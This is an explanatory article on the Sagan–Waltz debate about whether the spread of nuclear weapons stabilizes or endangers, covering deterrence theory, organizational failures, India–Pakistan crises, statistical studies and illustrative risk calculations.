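# The Sagan–Waltz debate: does the spread of nuclear weapons stabilize or endanger?

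## What Sagan and Waltz disagreed about

The Sagan–Waltz debate is a dispute in the study of international relations about what happens when more countries get nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013), an American political scientist who explained world politics by the balance of power among states, held that nuclear weapons make war too dangerous to start, so their slow spread would bring more peace. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, replied that the military organizations in charge of the weapons often fail to do what deterrence needs, and that more nuclear states would mean more chances of a war or accident that no leader wanted. The two wrote a book together in 1995 and revised it twice, but they never agreed.

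### The texts

Waltz (1981) made the optimistic case first, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better*, a long paper in the Adelphi series of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. He counted seven nuclear states, including India and Israel, and expected that the world would someday have "ten or twelve or eighteen". He preferred the word "spread" to "proliferation" because he thought only the great powers' arsenals had proliferated, while new countries had acquired nuclear weapons slowly.

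Sagan came to the question by studying accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he used a string of close calls with nuclear weapons, which he found in formerly classified American archives, to weigh two theories about hazardous technology. High reliability theory holds that backups, learning from error and a strong safety culture can make such systems extremely safe. Normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed, holds that systems which are both complex and tightly coupled (each step follows the last with little slack) will have serious accidents over time, however well people run them. Sagan sided with Perrow, and in 1994 he extended the argument to new nuclear states in "The Perils of Proliferation", published in *International Security*.

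Sagan and Waltz (1995) then wrote a book together, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, in which each contributed a chapter and a reply. Waltz's chapter restated his 1981 paper, and Sagan's, *More Will Be Worse*, reworked his earlier article. The 2003 edition, *A Debate Renewed*, came after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and after the attacks of September 2001. It added a chapter on South Asia and passages on terrorism and missile defence. For the 2012 edition, *An Enduring Debate*, Sagan and Waltz wrote about Iraq, North Korea and Iran (with Mira Rapp-Hooper) and about whether the world should abolish nuclear weapons, a question they had already debated in *The National Interest* in 2010.

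Both positions barely changed throughout, though Waltz updated his examples. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the second edition in The National Interest, pointed out that he had once written that a nuclear Libya would have to behave cautiously and later wrote the same of Iraq.

### The terms

Waltz complained that people constantly confuse deterrence with defence. Both are ways of persuading an enemy not to attack. Defence works by blocking the attack. France, for example, built the Maginot Line so that its fortifications would defeat an invading German army. Deterrence works by threatening a punishment that would outweigh any gain, and a purely deterrent force protects nothing directly. China in the 1970s could not have kept Soviet missiles out, but it might have destroyed a few Soviet cities in return, and Waltz thought that was enough to deter an attack.

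The threat of retaliation deters an enemy only if the weapons would survive that enemy's attack. A force that can survive an attack and still retaliate is called a second-strike force. American missile submarines are the standard example, because a Soviet strike that wrecked the land-based missiles would have left thousands of warheads at sea.

States also have two reasons to attack first. A preventive war is an attack on a rival that is growing stronger, before it becomes too dangerous to attack. Sagan's example is Pakistan, which went to war with India in September 1965 to take Kashmir before an expected Indian build-up was complete. A pre-emptive strike is meant to weaken an attack that the enemy seems about to make. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force in June 1967, although historians still disagree about whether Egypt was going to attack. Preventive war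 is mainly a temptation while a rival is still building its first weapons, but pre-emption may tempt a state in any later crisis, as long as it thinks it could destroy the other side's weapons before they are launched.

### Two things Waltz did not say

In 1981 Waltz wrote that gradual spread of nuclear weapons is "better than no spread and better than rapid ...", though he has a reputation for wanting everybody to have the bomb. He rejected the idea that the United States should promote nuclear weapons for the sake of peace, because that would replace one extreme policy with another. He argued that rapid change can itself be destabilizing, while slow change gives states time to get used to the weapons and learn what they can and cannot do with them. He advised deciding case by case, sometimes pressing a country to stop and sometimes quietly letting it carry on. In the later versions, he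 still specified that the spread he welcomed was "gradual".

Waltz's argument depended on nuclear weapons spreading slowly, and he predicted that they would. He never gave a figure for how slowly, though he said he would be surprised if the number of nuclear states, then seven, doubled in the 1980s. By one estimate he cited, more than forty countries could build nuclear weapons. Far fewer had done so, and he inferred that most did not much want them. He gave the same explanation in *Waltz Responds*, his side of the 2010 exchange, where he wrote that most countries feel secure enough without the bomb and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread, deserves little credit for the slow pace. He recalled that President Kennedy had speculated in 1963 about fifteen to twenty nuclear countries by 1975.

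Waltz was right that nuclear weapons would spread slowly. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count nine nuclear-armed states, two more than he counted 45 years earlier. It is harder to say whether he was right about the cause. During those decades the United States and others worked against the spread, and Waltz thought they had "tried too hard". If their pressure did much to slow the spread, easing off, as he recommended, might have sped it up, and his conclusion depends on the spread being slow. The count of nuclear states cannot settle this because it does not show what would have happened under less pressure.

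Waltz wrote that nuclear peace rests on rulers' "aversion to running catastrophic risks", which he explicitly distinguished from rationality. The other misreading of his argument is that it needs leaders to be rational, so that one madman with a bomb would refute it. A ruler can fear losing his capital city without calculating well or holding sensible beliefs about the world. Waltz's examples were Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, whom many people in 1981 considered irrational. He argued that both became cautious once someone threatened to punish them in a way that might remove them from power.

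Sagan quotes Waltz conceding elsewhere that one can, "for convenience", call this sensitivity to costs an assumption of rationality, so the misreading is not entirely the readers' fault. But the distinction matters for understanding what Sagan was attacking. *More Will Be Worse* separates its argument from the psychological objection that some leaders are too stupid or unstable for deterrence to work. Sagan grants that leaders mean to act rationally. His doubt is about what happens between the leader's intention and the missile crew. (He did not always keep to this. Sagan, in *Sagan Responds*, also from 2010, gave the prospect of leaders like Iran's Mahmoud Ahmadinejad getting the bomb as a reason to stop its spread, which is the older kind of objection.)

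### Common ground

Neither man thought leaders want a nuclear war. They also largely agreed on what stable deterrence requires. Sagan lists three requirements: no state launches a preventive war while a rival is catching up, both sides build forces that can survive a first strike, and the arsenals are not prone to accidental or unauthorized use. Waltz's 1981 list also includes survivable forces and protection against accidents, and adds that a state must not have to fire early, on what may be a false alarm, to save its weapons.

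Both also thought small arsenals were easier to manage than the superpowers' enormous ones. Waltz thought Americans worried about how new nuclear states would control their weapons because they were picturing an arsenal like America's. A small power might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its neighbours guess. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, Waltz accepted that the United States had far more warheads than deterrence requires. Sagan went further and suggested that the United States and Russia should become more like some of the newest nuclear states, with very few weapons, the components stored apart from the missiles and aircraft, and civilians in control of the warheads.

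Sagan and Waltz would probably have disagreed about the details. A bomb kept in pieces is hard to set off by mistake, but it is also slow to use, and an enemy who knows where the pieces are may see them as a target. Waltz always held that a nuclear force must at least be able to strike back.

The review in The National Interest argued from this overlap that if Sagan's objections all concern how states manage their weapons, he has conceded the heart of Waltz's case, which is that a world of well-run arsenals would be safer than a world without them. This seems a mostly fair reading of the chapter, since Sagan called nuclear weapons "a dangerous deterrent", which still counts them as a deterrent. But the concession is smaller than it sounds, because his whole argument is that many states will not run their arsenals well. The reviewer also rejected the premise that Sagan and Waltz shared, arguing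 that even perfectly secure arsenals would turn political disputes into contests of nerve.

### What the dispute turns on

A small calculation shows where the two part company. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that two rivals without nuclear weapons have a 2% chance of going to war each year. If both acquire them, the chance falls to 0.5%, but each armed state adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a nuclear accident. Arming the pair therefore lowers the yearly risk of war by 1.5 percentage points and raises the risk of an accident by 0.2 points. If no war turns nuclear, the two effects cancel when an accident is 1.5 ÷ 0.2 = 7.5 times as harmful as a war. If accidents are worse than that, arming the rivals does net harm.

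Whether 7.5 is a high threshold depends on how deadly the war would be. If the typical war between these rivals would kill 20,000 people, the break-even accident kills 150,000, which one bomb on a city might do. If the war would kill a million, the accident would have to kill 7.5 million, and it would probably have to set off a nuclear war to do that. The assumption that no war turns nuclear also favors Waltz's position. If one in ten of the remaining wars went nuclear and did as much harm as an accident, the break-even figure would drop from 7.5 to 6.2.

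The risk of an accident also grows with the number of nuclear states. If each state has a 0.1% chance of an accident each year, independent of other states and years, the chance of at least one accident in 50 years with nine nuclear states is 1 − 0.999⁴⁵⁰, or about 36%. With eighteen, the top of Waltz's range, it is about 59%. The benefit does not automatically grow with each new nuclear state, because a new one prevents a war only if it has a rival it might otherwise have fought.

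Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank in Washington, called the debate "a completely unfair fight" in Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. His argument holds only if a single failure outweighs all the wars that nuclear weapons prevent. Over 50 years, the invented pair of states would avoid an expected 0.75 wars and suffer an expected 0.1 accidents. An accident would badly damage the public reputation of Waltz's theory, but on these numbers the spread would be a mistake only if an accident were more than 7.5 times as bad as a war.

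Waltz would have objected to the accident term. In 1981 he called accidents a minor worry, since the owners of nuclear weapons have every incentive to look after them. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.01% per state raises the break-even figure to 75 and lowers the 50-year chance of an accident among eighteen states to about 9%. He also expected the damage to stay contained if weak states used their weapons, because he thought the great powers would keep out of it.

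Sagan also disputes some of the benefit Waltz claims for nuclear weapons. When Waltz wrote in 2010 that nuclear-armed states had never fought one another, Sagan answered with the Kargil War of 1999, in which India and Pakistan lost over a thousand soldiers a year after their nuclear tests. But his main objection is to using one accident rate for all nuclear states. He compared the superpowers' survival of the Cold War to a walk across thin ice, and two states getting across once is poor evidence that the next ones will. If new nuclear states are three times as accident-prone as the old ones, the break-even figure for a newly armed pair falls from 7.5 to 2.5, and with nine old holders and nine new ones the chance of an accident within 50 years is about 84%.

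## Waltz's argument: nuclear weapons make war too dangerous to start

Waltz began from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them. Each has to look after its own security, so the chance of war depends partly on how hard that is. If weapons make conquest easy, a state may attack a neighbour simply to protect itself, but it can safely leave the neighbour alone if conquest would be ruinous. Waltz thought nuclear weapons made conquest more ruinous than any earlier weapon had, even for small arsenals and alarming governments.

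### Why a slight risk deters

Waltz argued in 1981 that conventional wars start because leaders misjudge who will win and expect to survive if they lose. Britain and France entered the Crimean War in 1854 with vague plans, expecting an easy victory. In 1914 Germany and France each hoped to win, although both thought their forces were about equal. Japan could succeed in 1941 only if a series of unlikely events occurred. These governments were sane, but they took bad risks, believing that their losses would be limited if they failed.

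Nuclear weapons make the risk of starting a war easier to judge. A leader who attacks a conventional army has to guess how allies, generals and supply lines will perform over months or years, but one who attacks a nuclear state only needs to know that a few warheads could reach his cities. Whether he expects to lose two cities or ten hardly matters. He also cannot limit his losses by fighting well, because the damage depends mainly on how much restraint the enemy shows.

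A simple formula can express Waltz's logic, though he did not use one himself. Suppose an attacker gains G if the victim does not retaliate and loses L if it does, and p is the chance of retaliation. The attacker can expect a net gain only if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which means that p must be below G ÷ (G + L). If L is twice G, he can accept a risk of up to one in three. If L is 500 times G, any risk above 0.2% should deter him.

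Waltz argued that a threat to retaliate can deter a nuclear attack even if the attacker doubts it. To go ahead, the attacker would have to be almost certain that the victim would hold back, and no adviser could promise that. Waltz was answering an old worry that such threats aren't believable, since a country that has lost its cities gains nothing by destroying the enemy's and may provoke another strike. He added that people usually care more about keeping their own territory than an invader cares about taking it, and that a country with a secure deterrent has less reason to seize land for protection.

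The formula treats p as a fixed number, but p depends on what each side expects the other to do. The reviewer in The National Interest made this point with the example of 1939, when Hitler hoped that Britain would back down over Poland, Britain hoped that he would, and neither did. If two nuclear states both believed Waltz, each might hold firm, confident that the other would yield. The reviewer also pointed out that in 1962 the Kennedy administration accepted a showdown over the Soviet missiles in Cuba knowing that it could lead to general war. The administration would probably have invaded without a settlement, although it believed that some of the missiles would be ready to fire. Waltz used the same crisis as an example of caution, and the United States did not invade. But Kennedy and his advisers were apparently willing to run much more than a 0.2% risk for a stake they thought vital.

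### Why a few warheads are enough

Waltz thought new nuclear states could meet his three requirements for a deterrent force without much trouble: it can survive an attack, need not fire early, and is safe from accidental or unauthorized use. Warheads are small and light enough to hide and move, and a state without missiles could deliver them by truck or small boat. He argued that people who believe terrorists could hide a bomb should believe a government could too. An attacker would have to know how many warheads there were and where each one was, and be sure that nobody would move or fire any of them before the strike landed. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. A state that has hidden its weapons well has no need to fire early, and Waltz trusted the owners' self-interest to prevent accidents.

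Waltz tested his argument on a hard case, China facing the Soviet Union. A 1979 study he cited estimated that China had 60 to 80 medium-range missiles, as many intermediate-range missiles, and 80 obsolete bombers. Its author doubted that this was enough to deter the Soviets, since the missiles were inaccurate and the Soviets had almost certainly located nearly all of them. Waltz answered that locating nearly all of them was not enough. The ten largest Soviet cities held about a quarter of the country's urban population and industrial capacity, and he could think of no Soviet aim worth the risk of losing three or four of those cities.

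Some invented odds show how strong this argument is. Suppose a surprise attack on 200 Chinese missiles and bombers has a 98% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.98²⁰⁰, or just under 2%. If only one survivor in four reached a city, China would still have about a 63% chance of hitting at least one. With ten weapons instead of 200, that chance falls to about 5%, but even this feeble force poses about 25 times the risk that should stop the attacker in the earlier example.

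These odds depend heavily on the assumption of independence. A single mistake by the defender can expose many weapons at once, for example by letting the attacker read its messages or recognize its missile sites from the air. Sagan cites several such mistakes in his case against Waltz.

There is some evidence that an arsenal's ability to survive an attack matters more than its size. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins re-examined a 2013 study in which Matthew Kroenig concluded that the state with the larger nuclear arsenal tends to win crises. Once Higgins calculated the uncertainty correctly, the effect was no longer statistically significant, and a survivable arsenal predicted success more consistently than a superior one. Higgins calls the finding tentative because nuclear crises are rare.

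### Weak states, radical states and arms races

Many people who accept this reasoning for Washington and Moscow doubt it for poorer or more radical governments. Waltz expected those governments to be more careful. More than a quarter of Egyptians lived in four cities, and he could not see what government would risk them to destroy Israel. Attacking anonymously would not help, since the victim might blame whichever country it already disliked, and a nuclear Libya could suffer retaliation for somebody else's bomb. But a weak state's threat to use nuclear weapons in self-defence is easy to believe, because the state could quickly lose a conventional war.

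He also thought that governments that are radical at home rarely stay radical abroad, citing the Soviet Union and China. He argued that the least stable governments would probably never get the bomb, since a weapons programme takes years of steady administration and officers who want power prefer to command troops. He believed that even Hitler would have held back in the 1930s from any action that immediately threatened Germany with massive destruction. His answer for the Hitler of 1945, who had nothing left to lose, was weaker. He argued that subordinates might disobey Hitler and that no enemy would press a nuclear state to total defeat in the first place, though this would require great restraint from a winning army.

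Waltz concluded that arms races between nuclear states are pointless, because a larger force adds little once a small one is enough. Armies that expect to fight each other have to keep up with each other, but a force meant only to punish just has to be able to do unacceptable damage, whatever the other side buys. He also expected new nuclear states to spend less on conventional arms, and described a Pakistani bomb as an alternative to a ruinous conventional arms race with India.

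Countries have built up their arsenals even when, by Waltz's reasoning, more weapons were pointless. By his own figures, the United States had ten thousand warheads and the Soviet Union six thousand, though he thought hundreds could destroy either country. He attributed this excess to human error and folly, and expected that poorer countries would not want to copy it. But China, which he cited as showing no inclination to race, has roughly doubled its arsenal since 2020, and India and Pakistan have kept large conventional armies while building up their nuclear forces.

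### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan are probably the best test of Waltz's argument, because they are neighbours that had fought three wars before they tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. They fought again in May 1999, after Indian intelligence discovered Pakistani soldiers dug into the mountains near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir. According to Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, Indian troops and aircraft attacked them for almost two months without crossing the line. India's prime minister warned Washington that he might order attacks into Pakistan, and American satellites detected tanks and heavy artillery being readied. In July the Pakistani prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and agreed to withdraw.

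Waltz wrote in 2010 that the 1998 tests had ensured "a prolonged peace" between India and Pakistan, although they kept fighting over Kashmir for a time. Sagan replied that the Kargil conflict happened because Pakistan's generals saw their new nuclear arsenal as a shield behind which they could safely sneak soldiers into Indian territory. Waltz did not address this argument in his rejoinder.

Sagan blames the Pakistani army in particular. When it planned the operation in late 1998, it paid much more attention to tactical surprise than to how India and the rest of the world would react, and it is unclear how fully the generals briefed Sharif. At the height of the fighting, army leaders insisted that there was no chance of a full-scale war, while Sharif said he was trying to avoid a nuclear one. The same arsenal seems to have reassured the generals and frightened Sharif. Sagan also worried about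 the aftermath, because each country concluded that showing enough resolve would make the other back down next time.

Both readings fit a pattern that the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in 1965, now called the stability–instability paradox. When nuclear war is ruled out, rivals may feel freer to fight smaller wars. If some mountain posts are worth a tenth as much as the original prize in the formula above, the tolerable risk of nuclear retaliation falls from 0.2% to 0.02%, but the chance that soldiers on a remote ridge will provoke a nuclear strike may be smaller still. So Waltz can be right that nuclear weapons keep wars small even if Sagan is right that they helped to start this one. Waltz had accepted the paradox in the 2003 edition of their book, writing that nuclear weapons "tempt countries to fight small wars".

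Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, thinks most scholars have the mechanism backwards. If a conventional war were very unlikely to turn nuclear, Pakistan's bombs would not protect it from India's stronger army, so Pakistan would be cautious and India bold, which is the opposite of what happened at Kargil. Kapur argues that Pakistan could risk a small attack because a full-scale Indian reply might well have led to nuclear war, and because that danger would attract foreign mediators.

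The disagreement matters for policy because the usual version implies that anything that makes nuclear war less likely makes small wars more likely, while Kapur's version implies that reducing the nuclear danger might remove the protection it gives Pakistan. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) supports the usual trade-off with a formal model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely.

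It is also hard to say how much of India's restraint at Kargil was due to Pakistan's bomb. Ganguly (2008), in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, credits the bomb, arguing that a nationalist government that had just defied world opinion with its nuclear tests would not have held back for the sake of its image. Kapur cites India's army chief at the time, V. P. Malik, who said that political leaders wanted international support. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, compare these accounts and conclude that the available evidence is not enough to decide between them.

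Each of the major crises since Kargil began with an attack that India blamed on militants from Pakistan.

| Crisis | India's response | Pakistan's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–02: attacks on India's parliament and on soldiers' families | Months of mobilization, no attack | Mobilization |
| 2008: attacks in Mumbai | No military strike | None |
| 2016: attack on an army base at Uri | Raids across the Line of Control | Denied that the raids had happened |
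| 2019: bombing of a police convoy at Pulwama | Air strike inside Pakistan | Air strikes; shot down an Indian jet |
| 2025: gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam | Missile strikes as far as Pakistani Punjab, then on air bases | Drone and missile attacks, including on air bases |

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 ended in a ceasefire after four days, with no ground invasion, which Waltz could have cited in support of his argument. But India's responses have grown since 2008 and Pakistan's since 2016, which would be surprising if both sides were learning caution.

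Waltz expected fear of nuclear war to restrain states, but outsiders have also helped restrain India and Pakistan. The Stimson Center (2013) praised both the national leaders and the foreigners who helped them during Kargil and the crises of 2001–02 and 2008. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (February 2026), Sood judged that stable deterrence is lacking and that the two governments need outside help to de-escalate.

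The number of wars is also weak evidence for Waltz. India and Pakistan fought three in the 51 years before the 1998 tests and one in the 28 years since. At the old rate, a 28-year period would have about 1.6 wars on average, and one or none about half the time. The two countries also avoided war for the 27 years between 1971 and 1998, although neither had a usable arsenal for much of that time. The size of the wars is better evidence for him. In 1971 Pakistan lost its eastern half, which became Bangladesh, and nothing since the tests has come close to that.

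### What the statistics can show

Several political scientists have compared all pairs of countries instead of studying just one. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) did this and separated wars from lesser disputes. Disputes and wars were more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. When both had them, war was far less likely, but the states took more risks in low-level disputes, as the stability–instability paradox predicts.

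Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, noted that earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. An estimate that large usually means that the data contain almost no wars between such pairs, so the estimate can grow without limit and the model will fit no worse. Using methods they considered more appropriate, and accounting for how much the states had fought before, Bell and Miller found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to go to war, nor significantly more or less prone to low-level conflict. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict, but not more wars.

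A later re-analysis, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023), questioned that last result and attributed it to Bell and Miller's decision to pool all pairs of states as if they were alike. Other methods showed a robust deterrent effect but no robust emboldening effect. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, had reached a similar conclusion from all international crises between 1945 and 2000. Opponents of nuclear states were slower to turn to violence, but crises were about as common.

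These studies disagree partly because there are so few cases. Bailo and Goldsmith count only 44 nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010, and 25 of those had no conflict at all. Together, the pairs give 1,115 years of observation, compared with more than half a million for pairs without nuclear weapons. If Kargil was the only war in those 1,115 years, the rate was about 0.09% a year. But with only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.002% and 0.5%, even on the generous assumption that the years are independent. A finding of "not significantly less likely" is therefore compatible with a large pacifying effect or with none.

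The other difficulty is that states choose whether to arm. On Bailo and Goldsmith's scale, where the worst conflicts score 7, pairs of nuclear states average 0.25 and non-nuclear pairs 0.01. This difference hardly shows that the bomb causes conflict, because countries with dangerous enemies are the ones that want it. Most non-nuclear pairs, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have nothing to fight about. Five of the 44 nuclear pairs account for roughly 85% of the conflict in that group, and India and Pakistan alone account for about a quarter, so the nuclear average mostly reflects a few long-running rivalries.

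Bailo and Goldsmith tried to avoid this problem with a method called synthetic control. For each of three nuclear pairs (India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States), they combined data from other pairs into an artificial pair with a similar history of conflict before the weapons arrived, then compared the two afterwards. Only one of the three cases fitted the paradox. This is a much better comparison than Tanzania and Turkey, but it covers only three cases.

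### Arming America's allies

Waltz's reasoning also applies to countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. The French strategist Pierre Gallois had argued before him that no state would risk annihilation for an ally. *Reflections on nuclear optimism* (Woods, 2002) recounts that Gallois concluded America's allies should have their own nuclear weapons, with an American double-check on their use. Waltz likewise thought that Britain kept its nuclear force and France built one because of doubts about American protection, and he observed that NATO survived both decisions.

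The same doubts revived the argument in 2025 and 2026, as allies in Europe and Asia grew less sure of the United States. In March 2025 Prime Minister Donald Tusk told Poland's parliament that the country should look at options involving nuclear weapons. Advocates of arming allies such as Germany, Japan and South Korea can answer many of the usual fears about new nuclear states, because these countries are rich, stable democracies with firm civilian control of their armies.

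The main reply is that acquiring nuclear weapons is dangerous. An ally would need years to build a force that could survive an attack. During that time it might lose its American security guarantee, and a rival would have a reason to strike first, as Israel and the United States did against Iran in June 2025. Its neighbours might also build nuclear weapons.

Waltz's own theory gives the advocates only limited support. He thought Western Europe worried too much about American protection, because the United States might well retaliate for a major Soviet attack, and that possibility was enough to deter one. If a slight chance of retaliation is enough, an American guarantee can work without being very reliable. Advocates can answer that Poland would care more about Warsaw than the United States does, and Waltz did think that threats to retaliate are more credible from states defending themselves.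 But he welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons only if it was slow. If Poland, Germany, Japan and South Korea all acquired them within a few years, the number of nuclear states would rise from nine to thirteen, twice the increase of the previous 45 years.

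## Sagan's argument: military organizations fail to do what deterrence needs

Sagan expects the worst trouble in states that lack civilian control of the military. But most of his evidence comes from the United States, where civilian control has been strong, and he found that even there the military often resisted or undermined what stable deterrence requires. People who want Germany, Japan or South Korea to have nuclear weapons often cite firm civilian control of those countries' armed forces, but Sagan's findings suggest that such control may not be enough.

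### How organizations go wrong

Waltz expects states to do what is good for them. A nuclear state wants to survive, so he predicts that it will hide its weapons well and look after them. In *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan objects that this describes what states should do, not necessarily what they will do, because large organizations with interests of their own handle the weapons. He draws instead on organization theory, which studies how routines, limited information and competing internal interests shape what such organizations do.

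Nobody in a large organization can think everything through, so its members simplify. They follow standard procedures instead of judging each case, accept the first option that seems good enough, and look for information where they have found it before. They may also pursue a goal long after it has stopped serving its purpose. If commanders judge a unit on how fast it can launch, its members may stop asking whether a fast launch makes anybody safer.

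The members also want different things. Missile crews, their commanders, the rival services and the general staff compete for money, independence and promotion. What suits the air force may not suit the armed forces as a whole, let alone the country.

Sagan treats the United States as a hard test for his theory because its military is highly professional and civilians have long controlled it. If the problems appear there, he argues, they should be worse in states where the army runs the government, or where rulers who fear a coup promote loyal officers over competent ones. This is a good argument about what officers want, but a weaker one about accidents, because the United States had an enormous, complicated arsenal on constant alert, which by Sagan's own account makes accidents more likely.

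### Preventive war

Sagan's first requirement is that no state launches a preventive war while a rival is catching up. He thinks military officers are more tempted by such wars than civilians, partly because they are more likely to believe that war will come eventually and is better fought now than later. Their training also favours the offensive, which lets them choose the time and follow their own plan. They tend to see the diplomatic consequences, and governing a defeated enemy, as someone else's responsibility.

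In August 1953 General Nathan Twining, the head of the US Air Force, warned the other service chiefs that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy the United States, whose survival would then depend on "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". He wanted the military to be ready for decisions that might mean general war. The Air War College produced a plan to take control of Soviet airspace and threaten massive bombing unless Moscow withdrew from Eastern Europe and gave up its alliance with China. In mid-1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured deliberately starting a war before the Soviets had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a real menace.

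President Eisenhower refused. He doubted that war was inevitable, and in June 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok without a government. Sagan argues that the military's reasoning might have prevailed if civilians had not had wider concerns, though he does not claim that the United States came close to attacking.

Sagan found a more alarming case in India, whose army held an exercise called Brasstacks near the Pakistani border in the winter of 1986–87, with about 250,000 troops and 1,500 tanks. He argues that the army chief, General Sundarji, hoped to provoke a Pakistani response that would give India an excuse to destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme, whereas the usual explanation of the crisis that followed is that Pakistan mistook the exercise for an invasion. Sagan's evidence includes the memoirs of another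 senior general, who wrote that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi did not know of the plan. If this account is right, formal civilian control did not stop an officer from bringing two countries close to war, although Gandhi and his advisers rejected an attack once they discussed it.

Waltz had already considered the worry about officers by 1981. He thought soldiers might be more cautious than civilians, because generals dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what would happen after the first city is hit. He also argued that preventive strikes achieve little, because unless the attacker destroys the victim's ability to restart its nuclear program, it has to strike repeatedly or occupy the country. He concluded that Israel's bombing of Iraq's nuclear reactor in June 1981 had made Arab states more determined to get the bomb and more secretive about it.

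Waltz (2012), in *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb*, argued that an Iranian bomb would probably be the best outcome of the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme, because it would balance Israel's. In his view, Israel's attacks on Iraq, and on Syria in 2007, had preserved its regional nuclear monopoly for a while but had given its enemies a reason to end it. He also saw a danger in a compromise that left Iran without a bomb but able to build one quickly. That might satisfy Washington, but Israel would still feel threatened, and Iran would not yet have a bomb to deter it.

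Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, then attacked again in late February 2026 and started a wider war. Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal in June and began to negotiate a permanent one, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). By then the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, had no information on Iran's stock of enriched uranium, according to Ynetnews's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). In December Iran's nuclear chief said its own experts would rebuild the damaged plants, according to Iranian state media outlet PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

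Much of this fits Waltz's account. The attackers had to come back within nine months, and the inspectors now know less than they did before the bombing. But Waltz gave too little weight to delay. After the 1991 Gulf War, ten years after the Israeli raid, UN inspectors in Iraq found a crude, dangerously unstable bomb design but no finished weapon. A raid that delays a programme by ten years may be worthwhile if something else ends it in the meantime, as the war and the inspections did in Iraq.

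The attacks on Iran also fit Sagan's prediction that nuclear proliferation would tempt states into preventive attacks, but they hardly fit his explanation. Elected civilians ordered all of them, as they had the raid on Iraq. Before the 2026 war, the most senior American officer, General Dan Caine, reportedly saw a high risk of entanglement and American casualties. One source told Axios that Caine was not advocating a strike but would carry out whatever President Trump decided, and another said that he was realistic about what might follow, not sceptical (*Trump's top general warns of Iran strike risks*, 2026). Trump denied that Caine had warned him (Kemp and Dunlop, *Trump denies top US officer warned of Iran strike risks*, 2026) and said that the United States would win "easily".

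If the reports are accurate, the general worried about the aftermath, which Sagan says officers neglect, while the civilian expected a quick victory. One case does not refute a claim about officers in general, and Sagan never said that civilians could not choose preventive war. But the case weakens his remedy. He wanted the United States to encourage civilian control in new nuclear states to make such wars less likely, but civilian control will not help much when the civilians want to attack.

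### Survivable forces

The second requirement is a force that can survive a first strike. Waltz thought any sensible state would build one, but Sagan gives several reasons why officers might not. Shelters and decoys use up money that could buy more missiles. New ways of basing weapons may threaten established units. Officers who plan to strike first see less need for a force that can survive an attack. An organization also has little reason to review its habits before it has failed.

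Waltz blamed "fuzzy thinking" for the superpowers' oversized arsenals. Sagan also asked why such thinking could not lead a military organization to build a force that was too weak.

The US Navy's leaders did not at first want missile submarines. In the early 1950s they feared that the project would take money from traditional ships, and argued that the air force's Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, should pay for any missiles at sea. Even submariners thought their job was to sink ships with torpedoes. The missile's supporters in the navy eventually turned to a committee of civilian outsiders, which endorsed it. Missile submarines became the safest American nuclear force, but Sagan questions whether, or when, the United States would have built them without civilian pressure from above.

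Egypt's air force shows how military routines can leave weapons open to attack. In June 1967 Egypt had more than twice as many combat aircraft as Israel, and President Nasser said Israel's fear of them deterred war. The air force parked most of them wingtip to wingtip, which made them quicker to launch in an attack but easier to hit. It flew patrols at dawn, when it expected an Israeli strike, and ended them at 7:30. Israel attacked at 7:45, while the pilots were having breakfast, and destroyed nearly the whole force in the first hours of the war.

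Waltz could fairly answer that Israel could tolerate missing a few of these aircraft because they carried conventional bombs. If each had carried a nuclear weapon, a handful of survivors could have destroyed Israel's cities. Still, one habit left almost every Egyptian aircraft on the ground at once, and the invented odds for China's missiles excluded the possibility of many failing for the same reason.

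An attacker may also know that it has found such a weakness. In the early 1970s the US Navy tapped an undersea cable that led to a Soviet missile-submarine base. The Soviet navy had sent many unencrypted messages through it, and had put up a sign on the beach telling fishermen not to anchor near the cable. The Americans read the patrol orders and kept an attack submarine behind each Soviet missile submarine in the Pacific. Waltz's argument relied on the attacker's uncertainty, which the tap greatly reduced. The Soviet Union still had plenty of missiles on land, but a small nuclear state might have nothing else to fall back on.

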